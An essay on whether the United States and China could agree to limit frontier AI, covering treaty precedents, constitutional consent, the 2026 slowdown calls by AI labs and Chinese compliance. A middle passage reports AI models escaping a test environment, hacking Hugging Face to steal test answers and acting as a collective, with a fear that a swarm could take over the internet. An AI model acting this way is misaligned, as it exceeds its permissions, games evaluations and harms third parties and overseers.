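Older treaties give mixed evidence on whether weak agreements lead to stronger ones. The Vienna Convention required only research and cooperation on ozone, but governments agreed to binding limits two years later. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after half a century. The two superpowers agreed to set up the Washington-Moscow hotline in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. However, the earlier Cuban missile crisis may have led to each separately, in which case the hotline did little to bring about the treaty.

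In the ozone talks, the United States already wanted limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, so the Vienna Convention mainly gave governments a forum to act on political will that had other causes. A weak AI agreement could be useful in the same way, even if it created no political will.

By this test, the AI summits have gone backwards. Governments agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds but have not jointly published any. The summits have still been useful. Bletchley started a series of international scientific reports on AI safety, and several governments founded safety institutes. These make a future agreement easier to prepare, which matters if, as Wilkinson and colleagues think, governments will have only a short time to act after a crisis.

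The US-China talks have made some progress from a very low start. China was not part of the 2023 testing plan, but in 2026 the US Treasury secretary expected to exchange testing methods with it. Such an exchange would be a real change, but no one has yet reported one.

Setting up a channel is also much easier than getting a rival to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined, although the two countries already had ways to telephone each other. A written duty to answer an AI alert, with a named office on each side to receive it, would go beyond anything the two countries have published. Their next chance to agree to one is in Miami.

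## Who has to consent in the United States and China

In Miami, Trump and Xi could promise to answer each other's AI alerts without anyone else's consent. A limit on training frontier models would need many more people to agree, at least in the United States. Post and colleagues define political will to include the support of everyone who could block a measure, so political will depends on who those people are and what they want.

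### Four ways for the United States to make a promise

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The 17 least populous states, where about 7 percent of Americans live, elect 34 senators. No party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty normally needs votes from both parties.

Even with the Senate's consent to a treaty, the government might have no power to stop a company from training a model. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Congress had to pass such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty on AI training would probably need one too, and therefore a majority in the House of Representatives as well as 67 senators.

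The president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by simple majorities, although it usually takes 60 senators to end debate. Congress approved the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missile launchers this way in 1972. A single law could both approve an AI agreement and restrict AI companies.

A president acting alone can use only the powers the office already has, which include controlling chip exports but probably not imposing a general cap on AI training in the United States. A 1961 law also bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and opponents of an agreement could argue that the law covers frontier AI.

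The weakest option is a political commitment, which has no legal force. President Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was one, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

| Form | Who must agree | What it can bind | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | The country, and companies if Congress passes a law | By giving the notice the treaty requires, in practice without the Senate |
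| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority of both houses | The country and companies | Perhaps alone, but only Congress can repeal the law |
| Executive agreement | President | The country, within the president's existing powers | Alone, on the agreement's own terms |
| Political commitment | President | Nobody legally | At any time |

The Senate's two-thirds rule makes it hard for the United States to join a treaty but does little to keep it in one. President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who has the power to end a treaty. A law restricting AI companies would last longer, because a new president could not repeal it alone. Chinese leaders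 have watched the United States leave the Paris Agreement twice, so they might reasonably trust an American law more than a US signature on an international agreement.

### The calls for a slowdown

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for limits. In June OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

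The employees' statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", asked only for the tools for a slowdown and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A few days before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

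Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from that evening of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google, including DeepMind (about 2 percent). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who had signed. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording understated the danger. Mowshowitz replied that it was deliberately vague so that people who disagreed about how great the danger was could all sign.

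The requests grew stronger in September. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called on the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing that outsiders could verify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

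On 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI was speeding up the work of building better AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had acted like a devoted collective, attacking targets without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

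The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei ranked international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

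Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, endorsed the essay the same day. But the companies may not be free to take the second step alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause might break antitrust law, which forbids some agreements between competitors. The companies might therefore need the government's consent even for a voluntary slowdown.

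### How Washington responded

Trump answered two days later in a series of posts, calling fears about AI a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that a slowdown would waste the American lead over China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, suggests that Trump also had a more personal reason, because he had come to see the AI boom, with its data centres and rising stock market, as his own achievement.

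On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though it mentions the possibility of later laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

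By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for joint guardrails. The same day, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His language had softened since September, but he had not offered to restrict American developers or asked Congress for the power to do so.

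These events are also a small test of the view that only a crisis creates political will. The Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation alarmed the public and Congress. Within weeks, the president, who had called the danger a hoax, hosted a signing ceremony on AI safety. But the result was voluntary and domestic. The Hugging Face incident had done little economic damage and hurt nobody, so a worse one might produce a stronger result.

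Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will control them from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI did not seem to decide many races. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, which is as many senators as a treaty requires plus about 290 House members. Congress also cannot negotiate with China in his place. An international limit on training therefore needs Trump's consent until his term ends in January 2029.

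On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

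Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland estimates would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These are middle estimates from a model with very wide ranges. They suggest that Anthropic has accepted a burden, though a light one, before any law requires it.

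### Why worried voters may not produce a treaty

Most Americans share some of these concerns. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, while 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast". Between 24 and 28 September, the pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the population, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

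*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Competition with China, Trump's main argument against a slowdown, is therefore very important to fewer people than human control, the aim that advocates of a slowdown emphasise.

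People who want AI to develop more slowly may not want a treaty. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a teacher worried about children and a truck driver worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Congress could address either concern without China. If it did, some voters might feel that the government had dealt with AI.

The issue may also decide few people's votes. Suppose one in ten of the worried 64 percent would change their vote over AI. They would make up 6.4 percent of adults, and would be outnumbered if all of the 8 percent who think AI is developing too slowly did the same. Industries that would lose money from a limit also have more reason to lobby than the average voter. However, Transformer reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while groups favouring safety did well.

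Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI, either. Labow reports that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. This could help a treaty, since support from both parties is easier to build before an issue becomes partisan, but it gives senators little reason to lead on one. A senator who took the lead would need allies from states where data centres bring investment and from states where people resent them.

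Judging by the poll, a president who wanted to negotiate limits would probably not face a hostile public, at least at first. But senators have often voted on arms control without much pressure from voters in either direction, and opinion could change once opponents described the concessions involved, such as allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

### Whether the companies want restraint or protection

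Critics of the AI companies think the companies' proposals would mainly protect the firms already ahead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and concentrate power in Anthropic.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. He argues that the company would benefit from each of Amodei's proposals and could revise them once they got in its way. Karpf is particularly doubtful about outside evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there. He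 compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

On the day the September essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. The November outline would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. It would also let states go further and would not shield companies from lawsuits, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection would probably have asked for a single weak federal rule that overrode state laws. But Anthropic already does much of what these rules require, so it would find them easier to follow than a smaller rival would.

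Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, but Mowshowitz finds its record mixed. OpenAI's record is also mixed. In September, Altman said the company would delay its share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The companies' motives matter less for a treaty than the limits they would accept. DuPont also had commercial reasons to support the ozone treaty, and its support was still useful. The American AI companies have so far supported modest limits that would leave them in business and probably in the lead. Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Nvidia, which sells the chips, signed the accord, but a cap on compute would reduce its sales. A treaty like MIRI's would therefore face opposition from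 several companies that now favour pacing.

### Who decides in China

In China, far fewer people can block a treaty. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. A major concession on AI would almost certainly need his approval and that of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's small top leadership group. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, has the formal power to ratify important treaties but is very unlikely to defy the party's leaders.

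Officials can still delay a treaty the leadership does not want. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and later submitted it to its legislature, which has never ratified it. The most likely reason is that the United States has not ratified it either.

Below China's top leaders, the agencies that deal with AI want different things. The Cyberspace Administration mostly regulates what AI says to the public, the science and industry ministries promote Chinese technology, and the foreign and commerce ministries handle talks with other governments. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes how scholars, companies and officials shape rules before they reach the leadership. In April 2023, for example, regulators proposed requiring chatbot companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After objections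 from companies and experts, the final rules in July required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public.

Chinese developers would have mixed feelings about a limit. Their main shortage is compute, as Anthropic also argues in its case for export controls. A treaty that gave them access to better chips would help, but a cap that took effect soon might leave them permanently behind American companies. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so restrictions on open models would hurt them more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei might oppose reopening the market to American chips, because the American controls give them customers at home.

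### What Beijing has asked for

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported a role for the United Nations, called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed technological barriers and exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. Both times, China emphasised access to AI for developing countries.

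At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping said AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. This is some evidence that Beijing would accept rules on accidents and misuse, but only weak evidence that it would accept a limit on AI training, because China has never publicly proposed a specific one.

In August 2025, Beijing adopted a plan for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 90 percent use by 2030. Limiting the training of new frontier models would interfere less with this goal than limiting the use of existing ones. China might therefore prefer a treaty that limited both countries' training of next-generation models but let companies spread today's AI through the economy, provided that today's AI included the American models or equally good ones.

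China's demand for fewer barriers is the hardest to reconcile with American politics. Anthropic wants Congress to tighten chip controls while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and Amodei supports three bills on the subject in his November essay. He argues that the American lead gives the country room to be careful. If negotiators offered Beijing the chips it wants, they could lose the support of Anthropic and many senators. China would gain little from signing a deal without chips, beyond a safer rival.

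The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down without China's consent, since no other country can produce a frontier model. That depends on how long the American lead is. Finke estimates it at seven months. On that estimate, a waiting period that delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months would use up half to about 70 percent of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might also slow down, because they learn from American models. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, and so would require a deal with China. He would pause American AI research first, partly to convince Beijing that the United States was serious.

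### Where a Chinese promise could fail

Xi's signature would not guarantee that every Chinese company complied. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would let independent national regulators stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. But in China, party leaders can overrule a regulator, and the agencies responsible for AI tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. If those priorities changed, a regulator might report a large training run late or accept a misleading test.

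Chinese local governments are another weak point. Officials earn promotion partly through growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company in their province. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. An AI treaty could require central inspections from the start, which would help with disobedient provinces but not with a national government that decided to cheat.

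Companies could also look for gaps in the rules. A developer might train several models just below the compute threshold, some on smuggled chips, and combine them into a more capable one. American companies could try this too, but a Chinese company's staff would probably find it riskier to report the violation to foreigners.

These layers matter because compliance can fail at each one. If the leadership, the regulator, the local government and the company each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping the rules, the chance that all four would keep them would be only 66 percent. If central inspectors raised the chances for the regulator and the local government to 99 percent, the overall chance would rise to 79 percent.

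China's nuclear power industry is a more encouraging precedent. Its regulators are technically competent, though not independent of the party, and the IAEA inspects some Chinese facilities. OPCW inspectors also visit Chinese chemical plants, so Beijing does accept foreign inspectors in some civilian industries. But AI laboratories hold more valuable secrets than most chemical plants. Without an independent regulator, a treaty would probably need to rely on competence and outside checks.

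The Chinese leadership's incentives could also change. While China depends on foreign chips, other countries can threaten to cut off its supply if it breaks an agreement. Once China can make equally good chips in large numbers, that threat will have little effect. The United States has long been hard to threaten this way, and a new president could end its participation more openly. Each government therefore has reason to doubt how long the other would keep its promise.

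### Which consents are missing

In the United States, the first missing consent is President Trump's. If he objects because China would overtake a slower America, a verified limit on both countries would address that concern, and he should become more willing to agree as verification improves. If he thinks the danger is a hoax or wants the AI boom to continue for its own sake, no treaty text will persuade him. His statements support both readings, and a serious Chinese offer would be the best way to find out which is correct.

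The Senate has not consented either, but nobody has asked it to. A treaty with strong checks and an exit clause might win over senators who fear Chinese cheating, but not those who oppose any limit on American AI. The INF Treaty's inspections similarly won over senators who feared Soviet cheating. Negotiators could avoid the Senate's two-thirds requirement by seeking ordinary majorities in both houses, which looks more feasible in the new Congress, but they would still need a willing president.

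In China, Xi has yet to consent, and the terms may matter more there. The United States could offer chips and equal status in a treaty. An equal waiting period in both countries would roughly preserve the American lead, which might satisfy Trump, but Salib expects China to reject that kind of arrangement. A possible compromise is to let China buy better chips that stay in monitored data centres, which the United States could stop supplying if China cheated. This would give Beijing more compute and give Washington a way to see how Chinese developers used it. Nobody knows whether either side would accept it. China might see the monitoring as American control over its industry, and American hawks might see the sales as helping a rival.

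The two presidents could already agree, without Congress, on rules for reporting incidents or a ban on a few uses that neither wants. These would be political commitments or executive agreements, so the next American president could drop them. They would also leave AI companies free to keep training larger models.
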